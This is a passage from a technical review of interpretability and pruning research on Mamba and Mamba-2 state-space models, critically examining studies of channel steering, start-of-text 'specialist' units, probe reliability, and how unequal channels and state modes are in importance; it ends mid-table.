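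Mohan and colleagues chose layer 20 of 24 using a method that splits the model's weights into sparsely used parts. An entropy measure from this method reached 1.19 in layer 20, compared with 1.02 in layer 19 and 0.92 in layer 21, and they interpret the peak as an information bottleneck. But in their conference slides they equate high entropy with diverse information flow and low entropy with a bottleneck, which would put the bottleneck in the last two layers, where entropy averages 0.70. They have other evidence that layer 20 is unusual, because ablating the offset it uses to compute timesteps changed the model's predictions far more than ablating the corresponding offset in the neighbouring layers.

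Within layer 20 they looked for "delta-sensitive" coordinates, named after the timestep Δ. In practice they selected the coordinates whose values varied most across a large collection of text, which doesn't measure sensitivity to Δ. This gave 668 of the 768. They then silenced the coordinates one at a time and sorted them by the effect on next-token accuracy:

| Accuracy when the coordinate is silenced | Coordinates, as stated | Multiplied by |
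|---|---|---|
| Falls by more than 2% | 435 | 5 |
| Changes by 2% or less | 155 | 2 |
| Rises by more than 2% | 78 | Left alone |

The appendix doesn't match these counts. It gives the size of the group that is most harmful to silence as 27 coordinates, but lists 127 indices for it. If the listed indices are correct, the top row has 535 coordinates and the table covers all 768, so the variance filter excluded nothing.

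Even by the stated counts, the intervention amplifies 590 of the vector's 768 coordinates (77%), and the average factor over all 768 is about 3.5, so it is hard to call the change targeted. Multiplying the whole vector by 3.5 would be a useful comparison, because a similar gain would mean that the choice of coordinates hardly mattered.

### Silencing coordinates on factual prompts

Mohan and colleagues also ablated coordinates while the model processed factual statements. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss in nats, for nine relations such as a country's capital or a programme's original television network. Here are three of the nine:

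| Relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 35.2 | 51.5 | 0.38 |
| Original network | 44.6 | 220.4 | 1.60 |
| Capital | 40.2 | 231.1 | 1.75 |

Across all nine relations, the average rise was about one nat. In GPT-2 Small, a transformer of similar size, perplexity changed much less and fell for seven of them.

The text gives the effect on Mamba as a 394.1% increase in perplexity, but that figure is for the original network alone. The average of the nine percentages is about 198%. The appendix gives the same 394.1% for a different intervention, ablating circuits found with an autoencoder.

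Mohan and colleagues conclude that Mamba stores knowledge in relatively few overlapping subspaces. The results table includes no random coordinates for comparison, so the damage could reflect how much of the layer they removed. Their measurements of overlap are also evidence against the conclusion. In layer 0, the sets of coordinates they associate with two facts share about 744 of the 768 when the facts involve the same relation, and about 749 when they don't. In layer 21, the figures are 681 and 685. Facts with the same relation share more only in the last layer, 483 against 468.

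Through most of the model, two facts about capital cities share no more coordinates than a fact about a capital and a fact about something else. If single coordinates stood for things like "capital cities", the two facts about capitals should share more. The overlap depends on how many coordinates the method assigns to each fact, so this is only modest evidence against coordinates having single meanings.

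### Does amplification help?

The headline gain is 8.27%, averaged over several state-space models and six benchmarks. For Mamba-130M, the paper reports an average gain of 23.32% and a largest gain of 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. These two figures can't cover the same set of results, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Mohan and colleagues partly explain the discrepancy in their slides, where the figure of about 23% excludes benchmarks already near the top or bottom of the scale. They also say that both averages measure next-token accuracy, which on IFEval is a different skill from following an instruction.

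The control experiments on IFEval are harder to reconcile with a gain:

| What Mohan and colleagues amplified | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.5% |
| Delta-sensitive coordinates, layer 20 | 72.5% |
| Random coordinates, layer 20 | 67.0% |
| High-variance coordinates, layer 20 | 33.5% |
| Delta-sensitive coordinates, layers 18, 19, 21 and 22 | 59.0% to 69.0% |

Here the chosen intervention leaves accuracy exactly at the baseline, and the accompanying text uses the word "preserves". A mislabelled baseline could explain this. If 72.5% were the steered score and the true baseline were 55%, the gain would be 17.5 points. As published, though, the table shows that steering the selected coordinates does less harm than the alternatives but does not improve accuracy.

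The random control may also be less independent than it looks. If the random set contained as many coordinates as the selected set (590 of 768), the two sets would share at least 412.

Results on The Pile, the text collection used for tuning, suggest a small benefit at best. Mohan and colleagues tried 17 factors between 0.1 and 100. A factor of 5 raised next-token accuracy from 47.0% to 48.5%, a factor of 2 raised it to 47.4%, and a factor of 3 lowered it to 46.0%. The best gain, 1.5 points, could easily be partly luck, because they tried so many factors and the results were uneven.

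The ablation experiments have a baseline of 63.5% instead of 47.0%. Removing layer 20's activations raised accuracy to 77.0%, and removing the delta-sensitive coordinates raised it to 78.0%. Mohan and colleagues argue that both ablation and steering can help because the layer concentrates information too heavily. This could explain why removing the coordinates helps, but it is much less clear why making the same coordinates five times larger should relieve the problem, or why silencing most of them individually should hurt.

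The reported gains are larger on tests of long-context ability. The average on RULER, which includes finding a fact hidden in a long text, rose from 72.6% to 78.3%, and the average on Long Range Arena rose from 52.0% to 60.9%. But in the same comparison, the unmodified Mamba-130M scores 100% accuracy on LongBench v2, a benchmark of difficult questions about long documents. A model this small should not reach that score under the usual scoring, so the results reported alongside it are difficult to interpret.

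Mohan and colleagues also retrained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, to check that the bottleneck had been holding the model back. It scored higher still on RULER and Long Range Arena. But Stable-Mamba has three parallel recurrences, extra gates, sparse attention and several other changes, any of which could account for the improvement.

### An autoencoder with too few entries

The same study includes a sparse autoencoder, but its design makes it a poor basis for comparing coordinates with learned features. Its encoder compresses the 768 coordinates to 460 numbers and then to 230, whereas sparse autoencoders for interpretability normally have more entries than coordinates, to make room for features in superposition. If the layer represents more than 230 features, this autoencoder has to merge or drop some. Mohan and colleagues then fit a dictionary of 512 entries to the compressed output,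 but this larger dictionary can't recover what the compression lost.

The compressed features also correlate with properties fairly remote from meaning, namely the overall strength of the activations (0.87), token position (0.65) and sparsity (0.45). These general statistics of the input and activations don't identify a topic, a word class or a fact.

Mohan and colleagues also patched groups of dimensions from one run into another. Groups derived from the autoencoder had a causal effect of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for groups derived from linear probes, and neither kind alone was sufficient to produce the behaviour. They take this as a sign that Mamba's computation is distributed over cooperating groups. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that a small number of dominant subspaces carry most of the information.

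## Do the units that a probe picks out do the work?

Researchers can also choose channels by what they respond to, such as line breaks. A strong response to line breaks doesn't show that the model uses the channel to handle them. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Yuhang Jiang and Bowen Zhang looked for units that respond to the start of a text, silenced them, and checked whether silencing other units did as much damage. They tested channels in the original Mamba and heads in Mamba-2, but did not test RWKV.

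### The state sink

Transformers often give the first token of a text far more attention than its content seems to warrant, a pattern called the attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so some token has to receive the weight even when no earlier token is relevant. Mamba's timesteps don't have this constraint, but Jiang and Zhang found that they rise at the marker that begins a text and at line breaks. They call this the state sink. A large timestep overwrites much of the old memory, so the model may be clearing its state when a new passage begins.

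The model passes a number v through softplus(v) = log(1 + eᵛ) to get a positive timestep, but the probe uses v itself. Jiang and Zhang tested each unit on four classes of token (text start, line breaks, punctuation and whitespace) in 30 Wikipedia documents. For each class, they averaged the unit's v over tokens in the class and subtracted its average over tokens outside the class. They counted a unit as responding to a class if the difference was more than 0.5. A specialist responds to one class, a dual unit to two, and a generalist to three or four.

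This rule measures the change in v, which can differ greatly from the change in the timestep. If v rises from −5 to −4.4, the unit passes, although its timestep only grows from 0.007 to 0.012. If v rises from 0 to 0.4, the unit fails, although its timestep grows from 0.69 to 0.91. So a specialist doesn't necessarily overwrite much of its memory at the start of a text.

| Model | Units per layer | Start-of-text specialists | Dual units |
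|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130M | 1,536 channels | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Mamba, 370M | 2,048 channels | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Mamba, 1.4B | 4,096 channels | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Mamba, 2.8B | 5,120 channels | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Mamba-2, 130M | 24 heads | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 64 heads | 8.2% | 26.9% |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 80 heads | 5.0% | 35.4% |

From here on, "specialist" means a start-of-text specialist. Specialists are spread very unevenly across the layers. In the smallest Mamba, they make up 76% of the first layer and 0.5% of the median layer. In the 2.8B model, they make up 10% of the first layer and 92.9% of another layer.

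Other ways of measuring the sink pick out mostly different units. Jiang and Zhang compared the specialists with the top units on four other scores, including one for how long a unit retains its content and one for extreme activations. They had predicted an overlap above 0.4 for at least three of the four, where overlap is the number of shared units divided by the number in either set. The overlaps were between 0.07 and 0.15, and chance would give about 0.05. So it was unclear which units formed the state sink even before anyone silenced them.

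### Silencing specialist channels in the original Mamba

Jiang and Zhang silenced the specialists by setting their gates to zero. They measured the loss on the first eight tokens after the start of the text, then subtracted the loss after silencing an equal number of other channels chosen at random. In the 130M model, silencing the specialists raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than silencing the random channels, both on Wikipedia text and on a sample of The Pile. In the 2.8B model, the difference was 2.13 nats on Wikipedia and 1.64 on The Pile.

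The effects are large and similar in both text collections, so they are unlikely to depend on quirks of one collection. The probe clearly found channels that matter more than average for these predictions. But the experiment silenced around 7,000 channels in the small model and 96,000 in the large one, so it reveals little about what any single channel does. It also lacked a random-rotation control, which would have compared channels with mixtures of channels.

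The random control is also imperfect. Only 24% of the channels in the small model's first layer are not specialists, so no random set of other channels can match the specialists layer by layer. That layer accounts for 46% of the total effect at 130M, so some of the 3.76 nats may reflect which layers the experiment damaged. This is probably less of a problem at 2.8B, where the first layer accounts for 13% of the effect, although the layer with 92.9% specialists is just as hard to match.

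Jiang and Zhang also fixed the gate's input at 1, which holds the gate open at about 0.73 for every token. This did much more damage, raising the loss by 26.6 nats more than the random control at 130M on Wikipedia text, and by 19.9 nats more at 2.8B. They take this as a sign that the effect operates through Mamba's selection mechanism. But guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8 nats, so a model with a loss this high is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Holding the gates open adds content to the residual stream that the model would normally suppress. The result shows that these channels need a working gate, but it is a poor measure of how much they contribute in normal use.

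### A second set of heads with as large an effect

In the 2.7B Mamba-2 model, 254 of the 5,120 heads are specialists. Jiang and Zhang compared them with the 254 heads that had the strongest activations. The two sets share 13 heads, close to the 12.6 expected by chance, so specialists in this model are about as likely as other heads to be among the most active. In the 1.3B model, the sets have 251 heads each and share 11, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

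They silenced both sets, then separately silenced the heads the sets share and the remaining heads in each set. The table gives the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, in nats, beyond the rise from silencing a random set of the same size. "Start" is the loss on the first eight tokens of a text, and "line break" is the loss where the next token is a line break.

| Heads silenced | 1.3B, start | 2.7B, start | 1.3B, line break | 2.7B, line break |
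|---|---|---|---|---|
| All specialists | +0.81 | +1.70 | +1.76 | +6.79 |
| All most active heads | +3.22 | +2.40 | +8.24 | +7.34 |
| Shared heads only | +1.02 | +1.26 | +1.21 | +3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | +0.82 | −1.29 | +6.58 |
| Most active heads without the shared heads | +2.01 | −0.16 | +3.53 | +1.68 |

In every column, silencing the most active heads does at least as much damage as silencing the specialists. So the specialists are not the only heads that matter for these predictions, or even the ones that matter most. Comparing the specialists only with a random control would not have revealed this.

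The bottom three rows make it harder to say that two separate sets of heads do the same work. At 2.7B, ablating the 13 shared heads raises the loss by 1.26 nats at the start of a text, while ablating the rest of the most active heads does no more damage there than ablating random heads. At 1.3B, the specialists are the set that depends on the shared heads, because ablating the other 240 specialists does less damage than ablating random heads. Ablating what remains of either set without the shared heads does clear damage in only one of the four columns, line breaks at 2.7B.

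The specialist rule leaves out important heads, and at 1.3B most of the heads it includes are unimportant for these predictions. Despite the near-absence of overlap, it is much less certain that Mamba-2 has two independent sets of heads that handle the start of a text.

The 2.7B model may also have some redundancy. Silencing only the 241 most active heads outside the shared set seems to do no harm, but silencing them together with the 13 shared heads raises the damage from 1.26 to 2.40 nats. Perhaps the shared heads can make up for the loss of the others.

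The 1.3B results are sensitive to the choice of control heads and cut-off. With a different batch of random heads as the control, the specialists' effect on line breaks is +3.11 instead of +1.76. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the effect to −1.70. At 2.7B the effect stays positive at every cut-off that Jiang and Zhang tried. They registered their main experiments in advance but added the comparison of the two sets while revising the paper.

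### Heads that respond alike but act differently

Dual heads make up about a third of the heads in the 2.7B model. They are interesting mainly because they respond similarly to the start of a text and to line breaks. Jiang and Zhang listed the average v of every head for each of these two classes and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.89 for the dual heads and 0.54 for the specialists.

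A score of 0.89 is unremarkable, because random heads from the same layers reach 0.86 and generalists reach 0.91. The specialists are the exception, as expected, since the rule requires them to respond to the start of a text and not to line breaks.

The dual heads respond similarly to both kinds of boundary, but silencing them hurts predictions at only one, which suggests that similar responses don't mean similar functions. In the 2.7B model, silencing them raises the loss at the start of a text by 1.14 nats more than silencing random heads does. On line breaks in Wikipedia text, silencing all 1,810 dual heads lowers the loss by 0.87 nats, whereas silencing the same number of random heads raises it by about 4.9 nats.

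That doesn't necessarily mean that the dual heads were interfering, because the line-break score covers only positions where the next token is a line break, so a damaged model that predicts line breaks everywhere would do well on it. The result is also specific to Wikipedia. On The Pile, silencing the dual heads does 0.53 nats more damage than silencing random heads, and the specialists' effect on line breaks shrinks from 7.42 nats to 1.57. Jiang and Zhang suggest that line breaks follow a regular pattern in Wikipedia articles but have many different uses in The Pile's mix of code, books and web pages.

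So a head's response to boundary tokens doesn't predict the effect of removing it. This is the best supported of the three failures in Mamba-2, because it requires only that the dual heads and the specialists have different effects, and they do on both text collections.

### Changing the timestep and silencing the output

The probe selects heads by how their timestep varies from token to token. If the heads are useful because of this variation, removing it should do much of the damage that silencing them does. Jiang and Zhang removed it from the specialists, for example by leaving each head with the constant timestep that its learned offset produces. This changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

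Some difference was inevitable, because a head with a constant timestep still reads, stores and passes on its input, while a silenced head contributes nothing. Even so, 0.16 nats is a very small change for the property used to select these heads. The heads matter for these predictions, but apparently not because their timestep rises at boundaries.

*An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) provides some independent support for this. It examines how the most important state modes change from one passage to another. Bhattacharya divided the error from keeping the best half of the modes for each passage by the error from keeping the same half throughout, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the best modes never change. In the layers of Mamba-130M where they change most, the ratio was 0.70. Freezing the timestep at its average raised it only to 0.72,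 but freezing B, which controls how much of the input enters each mode, raised it to 0.96. He found the same pattern in two Mamba-2 models.

This is only weak support, since all the modes of a channel share a timestep. That leaves few ways to favour one mode over another, and fewer in Mamba-2, where the modes also share a decay rate. Bhattacharya's ratio also measures a layer's output, not the model's predictions.

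On a different task, the timestep has a large effect. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a name, followed by a long phone book, and asked for that person's number. Putting the word "target" before the right entry made the models much more accurate. The researchers then copied the timesteps of the number's ten digits from a run with this hint into a run without it. This raised accuracy nearly to the level with the hint, and copying in the other direction lowered it to the level without the hint. Multiplying the timesteps of these ten tokens by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

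The two results are compatible. The phone-book experiment changed the timesteps of every head in every layer, at exactly the tokens the model had to remember. Jiang and Zhang changed only the specialists and measured ordinary next-token predictions, many of which depend on recent words. The 0.16 nats is therefore not evidence that timesteps are unimportant in Mamba-2.

We could also overestimate the information a head carries if we judge by the damage from silencing it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example from a small transformer that answers questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. Their activations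 were nearly the same for every question, so the later layers depended on a constant signal from them, not on information about a particular city.

The same could be true of the specialist heads. Jiang and Zhang came closest to testing this with the units that specialise in line breaks. In two Mamba and two Mamba-2 models, replacing those units' gates with the average changed the loss on line breaks by at most 0.58 nats on Wikipedia and 0.04 nats on The Pile. The main experiment is therefore worth repeating with average gates or, better still, with outputs from other texts.

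### A retrieval test that reverses the pattern

Both Mamba and Mamba-2 depended on their specialist units in a task that required finding a fact hidden in a long text, although the results so far suggest that the specialist label is reliable for Mamba's channels and unreliable for Mamba-2's heads. Jiang and Zhang ran 30 trials with texts of 1,024 tokens on the largest model of each type. Both models succeeded in all 30. Silencing the specialists made them fail in all 30, while silencing random units caused no failures.

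Jiang and Zhang then tried a harder control. In each layer, they chose the non-specialists with the largest average absolute value of v, taking as many as there were specialists.

| Units silenced | Mamba 2.8B, 1,024 tokens | Mamba 2.8B, 2,048 tokens | Mamba-2 2.7B, 1,024 tokens | Mamba-2 2.7B, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Specialists | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
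| Random units | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-specialists with large v | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

Silencing the control channels in Mamba-2 does almost no harm, so the specialists' effect on retrieval there is not just due to large activations. In the original Mamba, silencing the control channels destroys retrieval completely, so retrieval depends just as much on channels that the probe rejected as on the specialists.

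One possible reason is that v can have a large absolute value because it is strongly negative, which gives a timestep close to zero. The control may therefore have picked out many of Mamba's slow channels, which the model would need in order to retrieve a fact from hundreds of tokens back. Checking the sign of v in the selected channels would show whether it did.

Whatever the reason, this result undermines the contrast between the two architectures. Jiang and Zhang suggest that several sets of channels may support retrieval in Mamba. They compared specialists with the most active units only in Mamba-2, so the evidence that single channels are reliable comes mainly from a comparison with random channels, a test that Mamba-2's specialists also pass.

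### Is the shared timestep responsible?

Jiang and Zhang suggest that the difference between the architectures arises because the channels of a Mamba-2 head share a timestep, which may force each head to handle several kinds of boundary at once. Many overlapping sets of heads would then share the work of handling each kind, and no probe for a single class would find them all.

A simpler explanation is that Mamba-2 has fewer units. To test this, they randomly grouped the channels in each layer of the 2.8B Mamba, averaged the responses in each group, and applied the specialist rule to the groups. With 64 channels per group, a layer has 80 groups, the same as the number of heads in a layer of the 2.7B Mamba-2. The share of specialists was 29.4% for single channels and 29.2% for groups of 64, compared with 5.0% in Mamba-2.

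This rules out less than it appears to. An average over 64 random channels is close to the average of the whole layer, so nearly all the groups in a layer get the same label. The total can therefore stay near 29% even when the labels no longer distinguish between units in the same layer. Real heads also learn to work together during training, unlike random groups.

For this reason Jiang and Zhang used groups of eight to measure the effect of silencing. Silencing the specialist groups raised the loss at the start of a text by 0.57 nats more than silencing random channels did. For specialist channels, the difference was 2.13 nats. The controls differed slightly, but the figures suggest that probing channels one at a time finds important ones better than probing random groups of eight, which is modest evidence for single channels as units.

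They also compared Mamba-2 with four Pythia transformers, which have 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In these models, a specialist is an attention head that gives the first token more than a tenth of its attention. Silencing the specialists raised the loss by 0.59 to 2.22 nats more than silencing random heads did, a range similar to Mamba-2's. But only 2% to 12% of the heads were dual, and silencing those changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. This fits the hypothesis, but an attention head also applies one set of weights to all of its coordinates, so sharing alone can't be the explanation. Also, the cut-offs for attention and for v aren't equivalent.

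The shares of dual units also fit poorly with the hypothesis that sharing a timestep forces a unit to respond to several classes. If it did, dual units should be much more common in Mamba-2. They make up 29.6% of the channels in the largest Mamba, compared with 26.9% and 35.4% of the heads in the two larger Mamba-2 models. The clear difference is in the share of specialists. Jiang and Zhang point out that the models also differ in head size, state size and training data, and that their experiments can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the shared timestep.

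Some functions in transformers also lack a unique location, even though transformers have no timestep. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for subnetworks that could work out who receives something in a sentence, penalising overlap with those already found. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96. Each got every answer right with all other connections switched off.

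Something similar happens with single neurons, which don't share a gate. In a second experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question that required two facts. Altering all 12 changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, altering either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to change it. So this kind of non-uniqueness doesn't require a shared timestep, although sharing one could still make it more common in Mamba-2.

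### Checking a result with a second probe

The comparison of specialists with the most active heads suggests a check that other researchers could use, and Jiang and Zhang recommend it for any result that rests on one probe:

1. Choose a set of units with the original probe.
2. Choose an equally large set with another reasonable probe for the same property.
3. Silence the units that only the original probe found. Separately, silence those that only the new probe found. Compare each with random units.

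If silencing each group on its own impairs the model, the function has no single location for either probe to find. If only one group has this effect, the other probe has missed important units. If neither does, the shared units are the best candidates, but each group may also be compensating for the loss of the other, so it is worth silencing both together.

In the 2.7B Mamba-2, the result of the check depends on which prediction is tested. Both groups matter for line breaks, but only the specialists matter at the start of a text. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

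The choice of method can affect which components are found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two methods to find the attention heads and feed-forward blocks behind six tasks in five transformers. The sets that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the sets that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

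Li and Subramani also measured how silencing the parts for one task affected the other tasks. With that same method, silencing a task's own parts lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than silencing another task's parts. The two-probe check would benefit from a similar test. Mamba-2's specialists affect the start of a text, line breaks and the retrieval of hidden facts, so they may be heads that the model needs for almost everything. Measuring the damage on tasks unrelated to boundaries would show whether the label "start-of-text specialist" is accurate.

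The check also works for dictionary features, since people name those by what they respond to as well. Applying it to RWKV versions 4 and 5 would require a probe for boundary tokens that uses the keys, because the decays in those versions are fixed. In version 6, a probe like Jiang and Zhang's would pick out state modes rather than channels.

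## How unequal are channels in importance when models are pruned?

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained model to make it smaller or faster, and it is also a very large ablation experiment. Researchers give every unit an importance score, delete the units with the lowest scores, and measure the damage, sometimes after retraining the model to recover. Deleting the low scorers should do much less damage than deleting the same number of units at random if a few units matter far more than the rest, and about the same damage if all units matter equally. Detecting inequality therefore requires a random baseline, which many pruning studies leave out.

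Most pruning research on Mamba deletes single weights or state modes, though several papers call these "channels". Only one of the studies below may have deleted channels in the sense used here, and its description is not clear enough to be sure.

### Single weights

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Efficient Unstructured Pruning of Mamba State-Space Models for Resource-Constrained Environments*, scored each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the loss. They deleted low-scoring weights in stages and fine-tuned the model after each stage. Removing half the weights raised the perplexity of a 370-million-parameter Mamba on Wikipedia text from 19.8 to 20.7. Removing the smallest half of the weights instead gave 21.5. Their method gave 21.7 with 70% of the weights removed. All these figures include retraining.

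They also found that about 20% of the parameters hold 80% of the total importance score. Some of this inequality is expected, because a score that multiplies two varying numbers tends to be lopsided. If weights and gradients were independent draws from bell curves centred on zero, the top 20% of the products would already hold about 59% of the total. Holding 80% of the score also doesn't mean that these parameters account for 80% of the model's performance.

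The study is also inconsistent about which parts matter. Deleting half of the recurrence's parameters raised perplexity by 0.4, and deleting half of the linear projections raised it by 2.0, yet Shihab and colleagues conclude that the recurrence's parameters are more critical.

A 370-million-parameter Mamba could lose 70% of its weights and still use every channel, because each channel has more than 3,000 weights in the projection matrices alone. Results from pruning individual weights therefore don't show how unequal channels are in importance.

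In *SparseSSM*, Tuo and Wang (2025) pruned learned decay rates, which are closer to channels. Mamba has one decay rate for each mode of each channel and stores it as a logarithm, log(−A). Tuo and Wang scored each stored number by multiplying its square by the mode's summed squared content, then set the lowest-scoring half of these numbers to zero without retraining. In Mamba-370M, average accuracy on five tasks fell only from 47.49% to 47.47%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 14.3 to 19.3, or 0.30 nats. Zeroing the smallest stored numbers instead raised perplexity to 291. Tuo and Wang did not include a baseline that zeroed numbers at random.

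Zeroing one of these numbers leaves the mode running, though, because when log(−A) is 0, A is −1, and the mode decays at that rate. The experiment therefore shows that the model still works when half of its decay rates share one value, not that it works without half of its memory.

Tuo and Wang noticed that the zeroed entries cluster heavily in certain modes, across many channels. If whole channels were expendable, the zeros should have clustered in those channels instead. This could mean that modes differ in importance more than channels do, but the score is biased toward this pattern. Training starts with log(−A) equal to log n for mode n in every channel, so the first mode starts with a score of zero everywhere, however much the model uses it.

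### State modes

The evidence of inequality is much better for state modes. *GHOST* scores a mode by multiplying its squared content by the square of its readout weight C, then adding up over tokens and channels. A mode scores highly only if it both holds something and passes it on. Tuo and Wang also ran a version of their method that deletes whole modes. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after each study deleted half the modes, without retraining:

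| Study and model | Before | Lowest scores deleted | Random modes deleted | Smallest weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GHOST*, Mamba-2 1.3B | 13.2 | 14.2 | 17.8 | 29.3 |
| Tuo and Wang, Mamba-370M | 14.3 | 18.1 | Not tested | 117.0 |

In the *GHOST* experiment, deleting well-chosen modes raised the loss by 0.08 nats, while deleting random ones raised it by 0.30. Deleting the modes with the smallest weights was worse than deleting at random. Removing only 10% of modes this way raised perplexity to 428, compared with 13.5 for a random 10%, so some modes with small weights must be essential to the model.

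The effect of random deletion also varies a lot between models. In the 780-million-parameter Mamba-2, deleting a random half of the modes raised perplexity from 15 to about 5,200. This may be because a few modes are indispensable and random deletion sometimes removes them, although the study used only one random seed.

NVIDIA found an even larger gap when it compressed Nemotron-3-Super, a 120.7-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and other layers. Each Mamba-2 layer has eight groups of heads, and each group has its own B and C and 128 modes. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the modes, leaving 96 per group. They call the modes "SSM channels", but they did not change the number of channels. They scored each mode by its average absolute contribution to the layer's gated output over 67 million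 tokens.

Before retraining, the model scored 68.8 on a set of benchmarks with its lowest-scoring modes deleted, and 7.4 with random modes deleted. Training the pruned model to imitate the original closed this gap. When most of the modes were deleted, however, deleting the lowest-scoring ones still gave better results than deleting at random, even after this training. A mode's importance therefore depends partly on the current state of the model, since the remaining modes can learn to replace the deleted ones if the cut is moderate.

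*PerfMamba* offers weaker evidence. It ranks the modes of the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 by their average timestep. Deleting up to 30% of them lowered accuracy on four tasks by an average of 0.7%. Deleting between 30% and 70% lowered it by 12.2%, and deleting more than 70% lowered it by 22.3%. The study reports no retraining and has no random or magnitude baseline.

The ranking in *PerfMamba* is also doubtful because, as *GHOST* points out, all the modes in a head share one timestep, which therefore can't distinguish them. *PerfMamba* describes dividing the modes among the heads, but each head has all 128, and 128 doesn't divide evenly by this model's 24 heads. If the ranking is close to arbitrary, the small loss from pruning 30% of the modes suggests that the model can do without almost any 30%. *GHOST* supports this, since randomly deleting 30% of the modes raised the larger model's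 perplexity only from 13.2 to 15.0.

### Channels and heads

In *On Pruning State-Space LLMs*, Ghattas, Hassid and Schwartz (2025) deleted several kinds of unit from the same models and measured average accuracy on six tasks. Their results are the closest thing to a pruning test of channels. These are the results for two of their four models after they deleted a quarter of the units. Phi-Mamba has Mamba-2 layers alongside ordinary feed-forward layers.

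| What they deleted | Mamba-2 2.7B | Mamba-2 2.7B, retrained | Phi-Mamba 1.5B | Phi-Mamba 1.5B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | – | 0.59 | – |
| Single weights | 0.53 | Not tested | 0.59 | Not tested |
| State modes | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Channels or heads ("head dimension") | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Whole heads, with correction | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.57 | Not tested |

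For single weights, the score multiplies a weight's size by the size of its input. For modes and the "head dimension", it uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would rise if they were removed. For whole heads, it measures how much an activation varies, and the method adds a constant to replace the average of what it deletes.

The "head dimension" row is the only one that may concern channels. The paper's text describes splitting each head's input matrix into as many parts as the head has channels and deleting the least important parts. But a figure also lists the decay and timestep parameters as deleted, and those belong to whole heads.

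Mamba-2's accuracy collapses on either reading. A model that guessed on the five multiple-choice tasks and failed completely on the sixth, LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, would average 0.29. The experiment has no random baseline, so it can't show that all channels are about equally essential. Deleting random channels might have been just as bad, or the score might have picked the wrong channels to delete.

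The comparison with modes is also uneven. In Mamba-2, deleting a quarter of the modes removes 0.5% of the layer's parameters, while the "head dimension" cut removes 24%. Deleting channels also rescales the remaining ones, because of Mamba-2's normalisation.

Another reason for caution is that *GHOST* used the same kind of gradient-based score to delete half the modes of the same 2.7B model, and perplexity rose only from 11.46 to 11.50. When Ghattas and colleagues deleted half, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Accuracy on six tasks and perplexity on Wikipedia text are different measures, but the gap is large enough that implementation details may matter.

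The clearest evidence that some channels matter more than others comes from an ablation study rather than pruning. In the largest Mamba, silencing the channels specialized for the start of text destroyed retrieval, while silencing the same number of random channels left it intact.

### Whole blocks

In *Mamba-Shedder*, Muñoz, Yuan and Jain (2025) deleted entire layers one at a time. At each step, they measured perplexity with each remaining layer removed in turn, then deleted the layer whose removal hurt perplexity least. Deleting 14 of 64 layers lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 59.9% to 53.8% in the 2.8B Mamba, and from 60.2% to 52.8% in the 2.7B Mamba-2.

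The order reversed when they deleted only the recurrence from 16 layers. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points in Mamba and by 0.4 in Mamba-2. With 20 recurrences deleted, Mamba-2 scored 58.6%, and fine-tuning raised this to 59.6%. There was no random baseline.

Every channel in a layer loses its memory at once, so this doesn't show how channels compare with each other. The "channel pruning" in the same paper applies to the feed-forward parts of hybrid models.

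### The exact cost of removing modes

All these scores rate each unit separately, but the cost of deleting a unit can depend on what else is missing. In July 2026, Bhattacharya showed how to calculate this exactly for the modes of a channel. The readout adds up the modes, and after the gate g(t), mode n contributes

mₙ(t) = g(t) · Cₙ(t) · hₙ(t)

The modes of a channel don't affect one another's content, so deleting a set of them simply removes their terms from the sum. For every pair of modes, Bhattacharya multiplies their contributions at each token and adds up the products:

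G_ij = Σₜ m_i(t) · m_j(t)

The squared error from deleting a set of modes is then the sum of the entries of G whose row and column are both in the set.

Suppose that over two tokens one mode contributes 1 and 0, and another contributes −0.9 and 0.436. Each mode's products with itself add up to 1, and the products between the two add up to −0.9:

| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
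| Mode 2 | −0.9 | 1 |

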